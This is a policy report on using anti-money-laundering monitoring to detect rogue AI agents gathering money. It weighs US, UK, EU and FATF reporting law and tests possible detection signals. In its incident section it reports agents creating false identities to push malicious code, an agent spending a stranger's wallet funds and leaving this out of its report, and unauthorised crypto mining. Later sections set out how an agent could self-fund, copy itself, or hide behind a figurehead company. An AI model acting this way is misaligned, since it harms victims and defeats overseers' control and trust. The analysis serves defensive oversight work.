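# Monitoring Financial Flows as an Early-Warning System for Rogue AI Activity

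## How financial monitoring works and what it would have to catch

Financial monitoring is the routine search of accounts and payments for signs of crime. Most governments require banks and payment firms to identify their customers, watch how they use their money, and report anything suspicious to a national agency. In the United States, this duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), banks meet it mainly by filing reports on large cash transactions and on suspicious activity.

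Financial monitoring is designed to catch people, but it might also catch AI agents that gather money outside human control. AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with other software, and they can now hold and spend money. Rogue AI activity means action by an AI system that no responsible person has authorised or can stop. In finance, this mainly means gathering money or buying resources such as computing power. An AI-controlled account is an account or wallet whose payments are decided by an AI system, whoever is named as the holder. Many of these accounts are harmless and are used for agent commerce, in which AI agents lawfully buy, sell and pay on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that is responsible for it. No bank or government agency has announced a search for accounts used in rogue AI activity, so evidence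 on how well such a search would work has to come from efforts to detect fraud, money laundering and terrorist financing.

### From a payment to an investigator

Imagine a small web-design company that receives $9,000 from a new client abroad and spends most of it the same afternoon on rented servers.

Someone opened the company's account months earlier. Every US bank must run a customer identification program, and *Suspicious Activity Reports*, guidance from the bank regulator OCC, traces this requirement to the USA PATRIOT Act. The wider duty, know your customer (KYC), is to establish who a customer is and what activity to expect from them. For a company, that includes identifying the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. At this stage the bank's staff have identity papers and a description of the business but no payments to examine, and the file may not show whether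 a person or a program will later give the instructions.

The $9,000 then passes through the bank's monitoring. Some banks rely on employees who read daily or monthly lists of large or unusual transactions, according to the FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that US examiners share. Larger banks typically run automated systems. Simpler systems apply fixed rules, while adaptive ones compare an account with its own history and with similar customers. Rules often draw on a typology, an official description of how a kind of financial crime works, usually with a list of red flags. A rule about a single payment can produce an alert within a day, but a pattern that shows only in a 30-day list takes longer to detect. The software works from the bank's own records of amounts, dates and counterparties, which do not show what the client's bank knows, what the servers are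 for, or who decided to rent them.

An alert is only a reason for someone to investigate. The share of flagged accounts that are really of the kind sought is called the precision. It depends on the base rate (the share of all monitored accounts that are true cases), the test's sensitivity (the share of true cases that it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of innocent accounts that it flags). If true cases are rare enough, even a good test will flag mostly innocent accounts.

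An analyst then checks the design company's customer file for an ordinary explanation. If the sum is at least $5,000, the bank must file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report, when it suspects crime or when the payments do not fit the customer and have no reasonable explanation. A new foreign client and a large server bill might meet that test, and one phone call could be enough to decide whether they do. Some banks avoid such work by de-risking, or closing and refusing whole classes of accounts because checking them one by one costs too much. The FFIEC acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

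An early-warning system would need prompt reports, but the law sets no fixed limit on how long a bank can review activity before concluding that it is suspicious. Examiners ask only for a "reasonable period of time", which BankersOnline's *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock* notes varies with the facts and with each institution's procedures. Once the bank reaches that conclusion, the article explains, it has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. In urgent cases, staff can call the police immediately.

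The SAR goes to the financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses such reports. In the United States this is FinCEN, part of the Treasury. Its staff can compare reports from different banks, which no single bank can do, but they see only what the banks chose or were required to send. Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN wrote about 540 analytical reports in the same year. Most SARs must therefore reach investigators, if they reach them at all, as entries in a database. Some 464 agencies can search it through FinCEN's own tool, but nearly all of the year's 63.9 million searches came through federal agencies' own linked systems.

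Some investigators do look for new leads. The IRS, the US tax authority, has criminal investigators on SAR review teams in 94 federal court districts. The teams meet regularly, pick out reports worth pursuing and assign them to an agency. An investigator who looks into the design company can combine the SAR with police records, subpoenas and interviews, and is the first person in the chain able to ask who is really running the company. By then, two or three months may easily have passed since the payment. This is an estimate based on the deadlines, because FinCEN counts searches in its review but not waiting times.

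FinCEN's Rapid Response Program is a faster channel for stolen money, but it depends on a victim noticing the loss and reporting it. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in fraud losses through the program, and domestic and foreign partner agencies froze half of it.

### How AI agents pay

In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) report that agent payments are at an early stage and that people typically still review and complete the purchase. An agent that pays by itself has four main ways to do so.

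The most familiar method is a delegated card credential, a substitute for the card number that a cardholder lets an agent use within set limits. Mastercard's Agent Pay works this way, according to *SoK*, a survey of agent payment systems by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026). The card network still approves each purchase separately, which preserves its usual checks but makes the method clumsy for frequent tiny payments. Other products connect the agent to a consumer's ordinary bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) traces this development to complaints that agents could not transact.

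For small automatic purchases, developers have turned to stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The x402 protocol builds payment into an ordinary web request. An agent requests data or a service from a server, which replies with a price, a currency and an address to pay. The agent then repeats its request with a payment or a signed authorisation attached, and the server checks this and delivers the data or service. A separate firm, called a facilitator, may submit the payment to the blockchain on the agent's behalf.

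Finally, an agent can hold the money itself in a self-custodied wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet whose keys are held by its user and not by a regulated firm. Whoever has the keys controls the funds, and nobody has to prove their identity. One operator can also run many wallets, called Sybils, that pose as separate users. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes the claim, often made by promoters, that such wallets make agents autonomous. It argues that a wallet only automates payment, since whoever operates the model or its servers can still switch them off. That seems right for today's agents, which means an operator who receives a warning could still act on it by shutting the agent down.

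The IMF paper separates an agent payment into three layers: deciding what to buy, authorising the payment, and settling it. Banks and card networks work in the second and third, so they receive a valid instruction but don't see the deliberation behind it, which happened on someone else's computer. Payment firms have begun to propose know your agent (KYA) checks, which would establish which AI agent is paying, for whom and within what limits. These checks would help with agents whose principals want them recognised.

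### Four cases

"Rogue AI with a bank account" can describe situations that look very different to a bank. Four of them cover most of the range.

| Case | Name on the account | Source of the money | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal earner | A false, stolen or borrowed identity | Fraud, theft or extortion | Victims, then their banks |
| Figurehead company | A real company with a human front | Lawful sales or services | The company's bank |
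| Misused account | The agent's own principal | The principal's funds or credit | The principal, then the card issuer or bank |
| Self-custodied wallet | None | Any of the above, or gifts | Blockchain analysts, and exchanges where the money changes form |

Existing monitoring is best suited to catching a rogue AI that earns money through crime, because banks already look for these offences and the victims have reason to complain. A bank might detect the crime without learning that an AI was involved.

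The figurehead company is much harder to detect. Its paperwork is genuine, its named owner exists and can be reached by phone, and its customers get what they paid for. The only thing wrong is that the owner does not control the business, and payments are poor evidence of that. A capable AI system could also make payments much like those of any ordinary small firm. Whether a bank could lawfully report such a company is a separate problem.

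Identity checks also fail to catch misuse of a principal's account, in this case because the identity is correct. Zhang and colleagues list misuse under valid authorisation among the unsolved problems of agent payments. The principal, who can read the account statement, has the best chance of spotting it.

A wallet with no regulated firm behind it is outside the reporting system until its holder deals with a business that has reporting duties. However, anyone can see its transactions on a public blockchain, unlike those of a bank account.

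### What agents have done so far

By December 2026 there were many documented cases of agents acting outside their instructions, in tests and in other people's systems, but few involved money.

The most closely described case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created several false identities to press a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI's staff had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the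 developers' safety filters, and some of the prompts contained mistakes, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The agents also didn't have to pass a bank's identity check, which is far harder than opening an account on a coding website.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. On 28 July general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the summer's incidents, which also included a Meta model exploiting a flaw at another company. In the same article, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to the phrase "going rogue", which she thinks hides the human decisions involved: "You ask an AI system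 to hack, and it hacks." Her point has some force. These actions were unauthorised, but the people responsible were able to stop them once they noticed.

OpenAI's public list of misbehaviour had 19 incidents in mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One is the closest recorded case to an agent taking money. On 26 June, a model was asked to get a trading app running on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where even test transactions carry a fee. It had no funded wallet and no permission to spend. The model checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens, paid the fee with those almost worthless tokens and left the spending out of its final report (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*).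 OpenAI discovered the payment 91 days later, on 25 September, in an audit of its own logs, which are far more revealing than any records a bank would have had.

The misused-account case also has a small precedent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records that OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly placed a $31.43 order after a user asked it to compare grocery prices. In March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that ROME, an agent from an Alibaba-affiliated team, attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training.

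No AI system has been documented accumulating money without a principal. The closest cases are experiments in which people set agents up to support themselves, and the agents did badly. In Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a developer in Poland reports giving an agent a wallet with 21.50 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and telling it to cover its own costs. After a month it had earned 1.11 USDC, against server costs that he puts at about $10 a day. He writes that the agent did competent work but almost nobody was buying. In a Japanese project, six agents received $600 each and no supervision. Five ran out of money and one was still running five months later, according to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a post on a software vendor's blog and not a strong source. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, by samiopenlife, appears to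 come from the surviving agent's own blog and puts its spending far above both its income and the $600. If both accounts are accurate, a person was still paying its costs.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. The evaluation group METR lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. None of those agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, and METR judges that the agents it had observed were far from able to sustain a rogue deployment against a determined shutdown effort. However, its staff cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves, and a figurehead company that escaped detection would not appear in any such list.

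### What a warning would have to precede

Financial records can be used for proactive flagging, which finds a suspect from transactions alone, or for retrospective tracing, which follows a suspect already identified by other means. Only proactive flagging gives early warning, and US figures suggest it is the less common use. According to FinCEN, IRS criminal investigators searched the reports in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened that year began with one. In FinCEN's own user survey, 86% of respondents said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination, but this figure doesn't show how often they did so, and FinCEN warns that the response rate was low.

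When would a flag on an AI-controlled account come too late? Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, offer a useful way to date it. They describe four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor pays the bills and can end the agent by stopping the process or withdrawing its credentials. The second begins when the agent breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is its running cost over the same period, which covers the model, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Such an agent no longer needs a sponsor, but whoever runs its host can still shut it down, however much money it has. At the third level, the agent spends its surplus on running copies of itself with other providers. Once new copies appear faster than people can remove them, closing one account or server no longer stops the agent. At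 the fourth level, it also rewrites its own methods as conditions change. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long, and later experiments have not changed that.

On this account, a useful warning has to arrive before the AI copies itself faster than the copies can be removed, and it has to reach someone who can cut off its servers or its money. An agent that earns money from odd jobs could take a long time to go from covering its own costs to copying itself. For an agent that earns money through crime, that period could be very short, since one large theft would pay for many servers at once. A process that allows 30 days to report a suspicion would probably be too slow to catch it.

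At the Polish developer's $10 a day, $5,000 would run an agent like his for about 500 days, so such an agent could operate on sums that banks rarely have to report. A system able to do serious damage would presumably need far more computing power, which would make its payments larger and easier to see.

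## Whether the law allows an AI-controlled account to be reported

A large payment for computing power gives no warning if the bank that sees it has no legal reason to report it. None of the main reporting laws mentions AI-controlled accounts. A US bank can still report one in some cases, because it must report activity it cannot explain. Banks in the UK and the EU generally need to suspect a crime or terrorist financing before they can report an account, so they would struggle to report an AI-run company whose income is legal.

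### The tests for a report

The US rule for banks is 31 CFR 1020.320, and eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* gives its full text. It applies to transactions that involve or add up to at least $5,000. The bank must file a SAR if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from illegal activity, or someone is using the transaction to disguise such money, including who controls it.
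- Someone designed the transaction to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act.
- The transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The threshold applies to totals, so an agent that makes only tiny payments can still reach it. The rule sets no period over which a bank should add up those payments.

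A bank that reports unexplained activity doesn't have to name a crime, so the US rule can cover transactions that turn out to be lawful. But the rule's opening sentence limits the duty to transactions "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation", and this ground for reporting no longer applies once the bank has a reasonable explanation. If the owner of the web-design company tells the bank that an AI agent now runs the business, that explains the activity, and running a business this way is legal. The ground is therefore most useful before the bank knows what explains the activity. Once the bank knows that software is in charge, the important question is whether anyone responsible can stop it, and the rule includes no test for this.

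Most other countries base their reporting rules on Recommendation 20 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It calls for financial institutions to report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime or relate to terrorist financing. FATF also expects institutions to examine unusual transactions with no apparent economic or lawful purpose, but they have to report what they find only if it points to crime or terrorism.

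In the UK, section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires people who work in banks and other regulated firms to report when they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that another person is engaged in money laundering, which means dealing with the benefits of crime. Failing to report is an offence, and there is no minimum sum. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal defined suspicion as thinking there is a possibility that is more than fanciful. A British bank can therefore report on weak evidence, as long as it is evidence of crime.

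From 10 July 2027, Article 69 of the EU's Regulation 2024/1624 will require banks to report funds or activities of any amount that they suspect are the proceeds of crime or relate to terrorist financing or criminal activity. This is somewhat wider than Recommendation 20, since an activity can be criminal even when the money comes from a legal source. A payment that doesn't fit the customer counts as evidence of a possible crime, but not as a separate ground for a report.

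The table applies these tests to the four cases.

| Case | US bank rule | FATF Recommendation 20 | UK | EU from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal earner | Yes, from $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Figurehead company with lawful income | Only if the bank cannot explain its payments | No | No | No, unless the bank suspects a related offence |
| Misused account | If the payments are out of character and unexplained | Only if the bank suspects theft or fraud | Only if the bank suspects theft or fraud | Only if the bank suspects a crime |
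| Self-custodied wallet | Not until the money reaches a regulated firm | Not until the money reaches a regulated firm | Not until the money reaches a regulated firm | Not until the money reaches a regulated firm |

### Voluntary reports and the safe harbour

A US bank may also file a report voluntarily, for example when the sum is below $5,000. The rule's safe harbour protects the bank and its staff from liability for the report and for not telling the customer about it. A voluntary report is permitted and protected only if it concerns a possible violation of law or regulation, so a bank that considers an AI-run company lawful but worrying has no clear right to report it.

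Federal appeals courts also disagree about how far the protection goes. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, required a good-faith suspicion that someone had broken the law. Two years later, in *Lee v. Bankers Trust*, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the protection did not require good faith. A bank in Miami that volunteered a report on a customer it believed to be law-abiding would seriously risk losing the protection. A bank that had to report because it couldn't explain the activity would be much safer, since the safe harbour also covers required reports.

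British and EU law also protect good-faith reports, but again only reports of suspected crime. The EU regulation protects them even if no crime took place.

### Does a false identity settle the matter?

One could argue that this legal question matters little, because an AI system has no passport and would have to use a false or stolen identity to open an account. That is a crime almost everywhere, and the bank could report it without determining whether an AI was involved.

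The argument that the law allows a report is mostly right if the AI earns its money through crime. In the United States, forged identity papers may also count as evasion, because they defeat the bank's identity checks. The argument is weaker if the AI earned the money honestly. Such earnings are hard to describe as the proceeds of crime under Recommendation 20, although the UK Act might cover them, since it includes property obtained "in connection with" criminal conduct.

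Strictly speaking, the argument also depends on there being a human offender, because criminal law applies to people and companies, and the UK duty refers to "another person". If an AI system forged documents without instructions from anyone, it is unclear whether anyone would have committed an offence. This uncertainty should rarely prevent a report, because a bank that finds forged documents will assume that a person forged them.

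But an AI with a willing figurehead doesn't need a false identity. If the bank asks who manages the company, the figurehead can give their own name, since as its director they are legally responsible for managing it. A British director who does whatever an AI system suggests may breach the duty to exercise independent judgment under the Companies Act 2006, but that would be a civil matter, not a crime.

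An agent can also misuse its principal's account without a false identity. If the principal complained, they would enter a dispute with the bank over who should bear the loss. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* predicts that such disputes will test consumer-protection and card-network rules, as customers contest payments their agents authorised. The matter may end with a refund unless someone suspects fraud.

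An AI that uses a self-custodied wallet may have no firm to deceive. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* traces this gap to FinCEN's 2013 guidance, which treats businesses that exchange or issue virtual currency as money transmitters but not people who merely use it. Exchanges, like other US money services businesses, must report suspicious transactions, and their threshold is only $2,000. But an agent that earns and spends stablecoins might not need an exchange for a long time.

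### Who the customer is when software decides

An AI system cannot be a bank's customer, because US rules define a person as an individual, a company or another entity with legal personality, and no AI system qualifies. The customer is whoever holds the account, and an agent with access to it is legally closer to accounting software than to an employee. KPMG, a consultancy, advises firms to assume that all existing US duties apply to agent payments, because the rules don't exempt them. It also recommends recording who built an agent and what it is allowed to do, which is one of several proposals for "know your agent" (KYA) checks.

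This works well when the customer is in charge, since it gives the bank someone to call. Under a 2016 US rule, a company's beneficial owners are anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. Under FATF's standards, if nobody appears to own or control the company, the bank records a senior manager instead. The form therefore always has a human name on it. Beneficial-ownership rules can reveal a person hiding behind a company, but they give the bank no way to record that nobody is in control.

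The United States has also abandoned most of its national register of company owners. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, companies began reporting their owners to FinCEN in January 2024. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted domestic companies, which made up about 99% of the entities previously covered, according to the congressional audit office's *Illicit Finance* (GAO, 2026). FinCEN made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report, and only their non-US owners (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Banks had hoped to check their customers against the register (Sanneh, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, 2026). Nearly two dozen states are suing over the rollback, which they call an illegal repeal of an act of Congress (Law360, *AGs Sue To Block Treasury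 Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*).

The register would not have exposed a willing figurehead with one company, because that company would have truthfully listed a human owner. It might have shown one person fronting for 40 companies with accounts at different banks. Investigators made little use of it. Six federal agencies had access in a pilot, but GAO found that their searches fell sharply in October 2024, months before the exemption. Three of the agencies later left. FinCEN blamed lawsuits and changes to the programme as well as the exemption.

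FATF criticised the exemption in its evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026. The most detailed account is *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece that quotes the evaluation at length. FATF called the US system mature and highly capable overall, with good results on nine of eleven outcomes. But it rated transparency about company ownership "Low", as it had in 2016, and found that the US had not shown that the narrower reporting was proportionate to the risk. It also rated the supervision of non-financial professions "Low". Lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents, who might be the first to meet a figurehead, still have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties.

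FATF's assessors accepted that US authorities can find the owners of companies in complex investigations, but objected that scattered and slow information prevents a "systematic and proactive approach". This hinders proactive flagging more than tracing after the fact.

The damage may grow because, Pycraft reports, FinCEN plans to delete the information it holds on US persons, citing privacy, security and public trust. It had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the exemption. The National Archives, which must approve the disposal of such records, took comments until 30 November and had not announced a decision by 1 December.

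### Changes to US programme rules in 2026

US regulators are also rewriting the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed what it called a fundamental reform. Banks would have to include the government's list of priorities in their risk assessments and focus more on higher-risk customers. Supervisors would concentrate more on significant or systemic failures than on technical ones. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. These were still proposals in late October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether they would make supervision smarter or weaker.

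The proposals would not change the grounds for filing a SAR. The law firm Orrick concludes in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) that they would not alter the basic structure of banks' duties, and doubts that banks would change much. For AI-controlled accounts, the list of priorities matters more. The current list dates from June 2021 and covers cybercrime and fraud but not rogue AI activity, so a bank that followed the new rules closely would have little reason to look for it. The law requires the Treasury to update the list at least every four years, so an update is overdue. Adding rogue AI activity to the list would be a fairly easy way to draw banks' attention to it.

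Other changes point towards less data collection. A November proposal would confirm that banks needn't collect ownership information again each time an existing company customer opens another account, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). This would save banks repetitive work but remove one chance to notice a change in who controls a company. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds for banks. In November, FinCEN also dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identity data on cross-border transfers from $250 and to include cryptocurrency, so the threshold stays at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

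### Ways to widen the mandate

The easiest step is for an FIU to publish an advisory describing the signs of an account that no responsible person controls. The FIU would also ask banks to include a set phrase in any report about such an account, so that analysts can find all of these reports. FinCEN did this for cryptocurrency investment scams in September 2023 and for deepfake fraud in 2024. According to Morrison Foerster, it later identified 33,904 reports on the cryptocurrency scams, filed between September 2023 and December 2025 and covering about $12.7 billion. An advisory needs no new law, but the FIU must first have some cases to describe, and an advisory cannot widen the legal test for reporting. In the US, the FIU could use one to explain when an AI-controlled account counts as unexplained activity. In the UK or the EU, an FIU could only help banks recognise crimes that they already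 have to report.

FinCEN can also order particular businesses to send it extra information for a limited time. One current order, running from September 2026 to 1 March 2027, makes money services businesses in certain areas near the Mexican border report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious. FinCEN dropped counties in California and Arizona when it reissued the order. This order is the clearest existing precedent for collecting data on lawful payments. A similar one could, for example, cover a few payment firms whose business customers rely heavily on AI agents. The data would help show how common AI-controlled accounts are, but the order would not provide permanent monitoring, since each order lasts at most 180 days unless FinCEN renews it.

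A new criminal offence would have more effect outside the United States, where reporting duties follow the criminal law. A legislature could make it a crime to lend one's name to an account knowing that an AI system controls it and that no responsible person can stop it. Any fee for lending the name would then be proceeds of crime, and a British bank that suspected the arrangement would have to report it. In the EU, the offence would normally need a maximum sentence of more than one year to have this effect. It would be hard to draft, because a broad version could criminalise careless small businesses. Even a good version would not cover an AI system that had no human accomplice.

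Changing FATF's standards would reach the most countries. Terrorist financing is a precedent, since the money often comes from lawful wages or donations and is reportable because of its purpose. FATF extended its standards to terrorist financing in October 2001, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and required countries to make it a crime. AI has caused no comparable shock, and without one, agreement would probably take years. A standard also doesn't guarantee compliance. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the US rating on company ownership rules from non-compliant to largely compliant, but by 2026 it had fallen to partially compliant.

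In the US, an advisory looks like the sensible first step, followed by a temporary order if banks' reports suggest there are AI-controlled accounts to find. In the UK and the EU, reporting rules would cover the figurehead company only if a new offence or a new reporting ground were created.

### Objections to reporting lawful activity

People should be able to know what conduct will bring them to the attention of the state. The criminal law gives them a rough guide, but a standard based on what a bank finds odd does not. SARs are also secret. A US bank must refuse to hand one over even if a private party subpoenas it, so a customer who has been wrongly reported will probably never find out or get a chance to object. Because the safe harbour protects the bank from liability, a careless report harms only the person it names. Small firms that automate early would be most likely to suffer, particularly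 if their banks found it easier to close their accounts.

Defenders of reporting can reply that US banks have reported unexplained activity for decades and that a report is not an accusation. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in their bank's records. European law is more restrictive. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the general public's access to ownership registers as a disproportionate interference with privacy, though it left the authorities' access in place. A European duty to report lawful AI-run companies would have to pass the same proportionality test. Because there is no documented case of an AI gathering money by itself, the duty's defenders would have little evidence to offer the court.

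Governments may also find other uses for these powers. The November proposal on ownership checks also confirms that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale warns banks that future administrations may examine whether they passed on such information to help immigration enforcement. A power to report customers for how they use AI could similarly end up being used for competition policy or to police unpopular software.

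The grounds for a report should be narrow. The use of an AI agent should not be a reason for one, but the absence of anyone who can answer for the agent might be. A bank can often check this by asking the customer. In September 2026, US regulators confirmed that banks may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds without breaching the secrecy of suspicious activity reports, as long as they don't reveal that a report exists. An honest owner with an unusual business could then explain the activity in a few minutes. A coached figurehead could do the same, so asking protects innocent customers better than it catches rogue AI.

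## Signals that might set an AI-controlled account apart

A bank will ask an owner to explain an account only if something has drawn its attention to that account. Monitoring software could look for signs of AI control, such as payments at all hours or a balance that nobody draws on. Most of these signs show only that a program operates the account, which is also true of many lawful accounts.

A bank looking for rogue AI activity has three separate questions to answer:

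- Is the account automated?
- Does a human principal stand behind it?
- Is the system acting against its principal's wishes?

An early-warning system should ignore a payroll program, which is automated but follows its principal's instructions. It should flag cases like the OpenAI model that spent tokens from a stranger's wallet in June 2026, which had a principal but no permission to spend. It should also flag a figurehead company run by an AI with no principal, even though that AI isn't disobeying anyone.

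Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies told a forum in September that financial firms must ask of an agent, "Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" (Gordon, 2026, *'Know your agent'*). A bank looking for rogue AI activity would have to infer the answers from the account.

Existing payment controls are of limited help because they were designed for people. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that KYC and multifactor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, assume a human who explicitly approves transactions. Most payment rules also require that a bank can trace a payment to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent, whereas an AI agent may make many payments under one general mandate. They add that fraud models based on human behaviour become ineffective when AI agents start the payments.

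They give no measurements for this last claim, and it may be too strong for now, since an agent's payments could stand out because they don't look human. Such payments will stand out less as lawful agents become common. Agent traffic rose 450% in 2025, driven mainly by card payments and logins to gaming and gambling sites, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions figures in Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*.

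### Timing and pace of payments

A bank records when each payment leaves an account, so it can tell how many there are, how regular they are and whether they stop at night. Card networks and payment processors can do the same for the payments they handle. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) explains that these patterns might reveal an AI agent because it can respond in milliseconds and work without a break, while most digital systems assume users who rest and act at human speed.

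Overnight activity does not by itself show that an AI controls an account, because trading software, subscription billing and automated shops also run all night. Some AI-run businesses also keep ordinary hours. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a small company whose AI operator has a $100 budget and works in scheduled sessions a few times a day, so its payments could all fall within office hours.

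No published study appears to have tested whether timing in bank records can separate AI-controlled accounts from others. The nearest evidence comes from *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), which simulated payment sessions using data from real agent payments. Its detectors flagged 11% of the sessions in which an agent broke a rule about the pace of its payments, compared with 6.5% of honest sessions. Only 37 sessions involved such a violation, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

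The data also suggest that rapid payments can have an ordinary explanation. The median payment was $0.007, although the real payments came from six agents, one of which made 82% of them. At that size, an agent would have to make about 714,000 payments to reach the $5,000 reporting threshold for US banks.

### Device and session data

When customers use online banking, their bank can record their device, browser and network address, and how they type, scroll and move the mouse. An online shop can record the same details about a buyer, but the banks that handle the payment don't normally receive them. Researchers have tested this kind of data far more than any other signal, though on experimental websites rather than in banks.

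In controlled tests, agents are easy to tell from people. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, asked seven browsing agents and 56 students to book flights, shop and post in a forum on a website built for the study. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movement reached an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1 (F1 combines sensitivity and precision). For example, only the students moved the mouse continuously between clicks. Browser details such as screen size and fonts gave an F1 of only 0.82, largely because some of the agents shared them. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, separated six agents, human visitors and older web crawlers with 100% accuracy, but after a visitor's first three requests the F1 was only somewhat above 0.6.

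When Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a task missing from its training data, the F1 for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Part of this fall may come from mistaking one agent for another, which would matter little to a bank. Adding browser details raised the F1 to at least 0.93. But these details were probably more useful in this test than they would be to a bank, because the students used their own computers while the agents ran on a few test machines or their makers' servers.

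Older detectors do worse because they classify every visitor as either a person or a bot. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) found that three of four such detectors mistook 30% to 39% of agents for people. When the researchers added agents as a separate category, their classifiers identified every agent. This result may overstate the classifiers' accuracy. The people were recorded solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, while the agents filled in forms and read pages, so the classifiers may have partly learned to tell the tasks apart.

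Common defences also let many agents through. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that some of their six agents got past every defence they tried, even though network and browser data distinguished all six from people. In Wang and colleagues' test, the free tool from the web-security company Cloudflare fully blocked only one of seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself.

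These methods detect the software that operates the browser. Choudhary and colleagues stress that their signal is not evidence of reasoning, and it would be the same whether an agent was buying groceries for its owner or had no owner. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers could identify which of 14 AI models was controlling a browser. They reached an F1 of up to 0.96, but this fell almost to chance when the software connecting the model to the browser was changed. The classifiers also struggled to recognise when a model was not in their training data. A bank might well face this problem, since a rogue AI could be running on a set-up that nobody had recorded.

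Online surveys face a similar problem because they pay participants, which attracts bots. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that evaded a wide range of quality checks, according to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, had better results with its own checker, which caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). With only 124 surveys from people, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%, which would be a serious problem for a bank with millions of customers.

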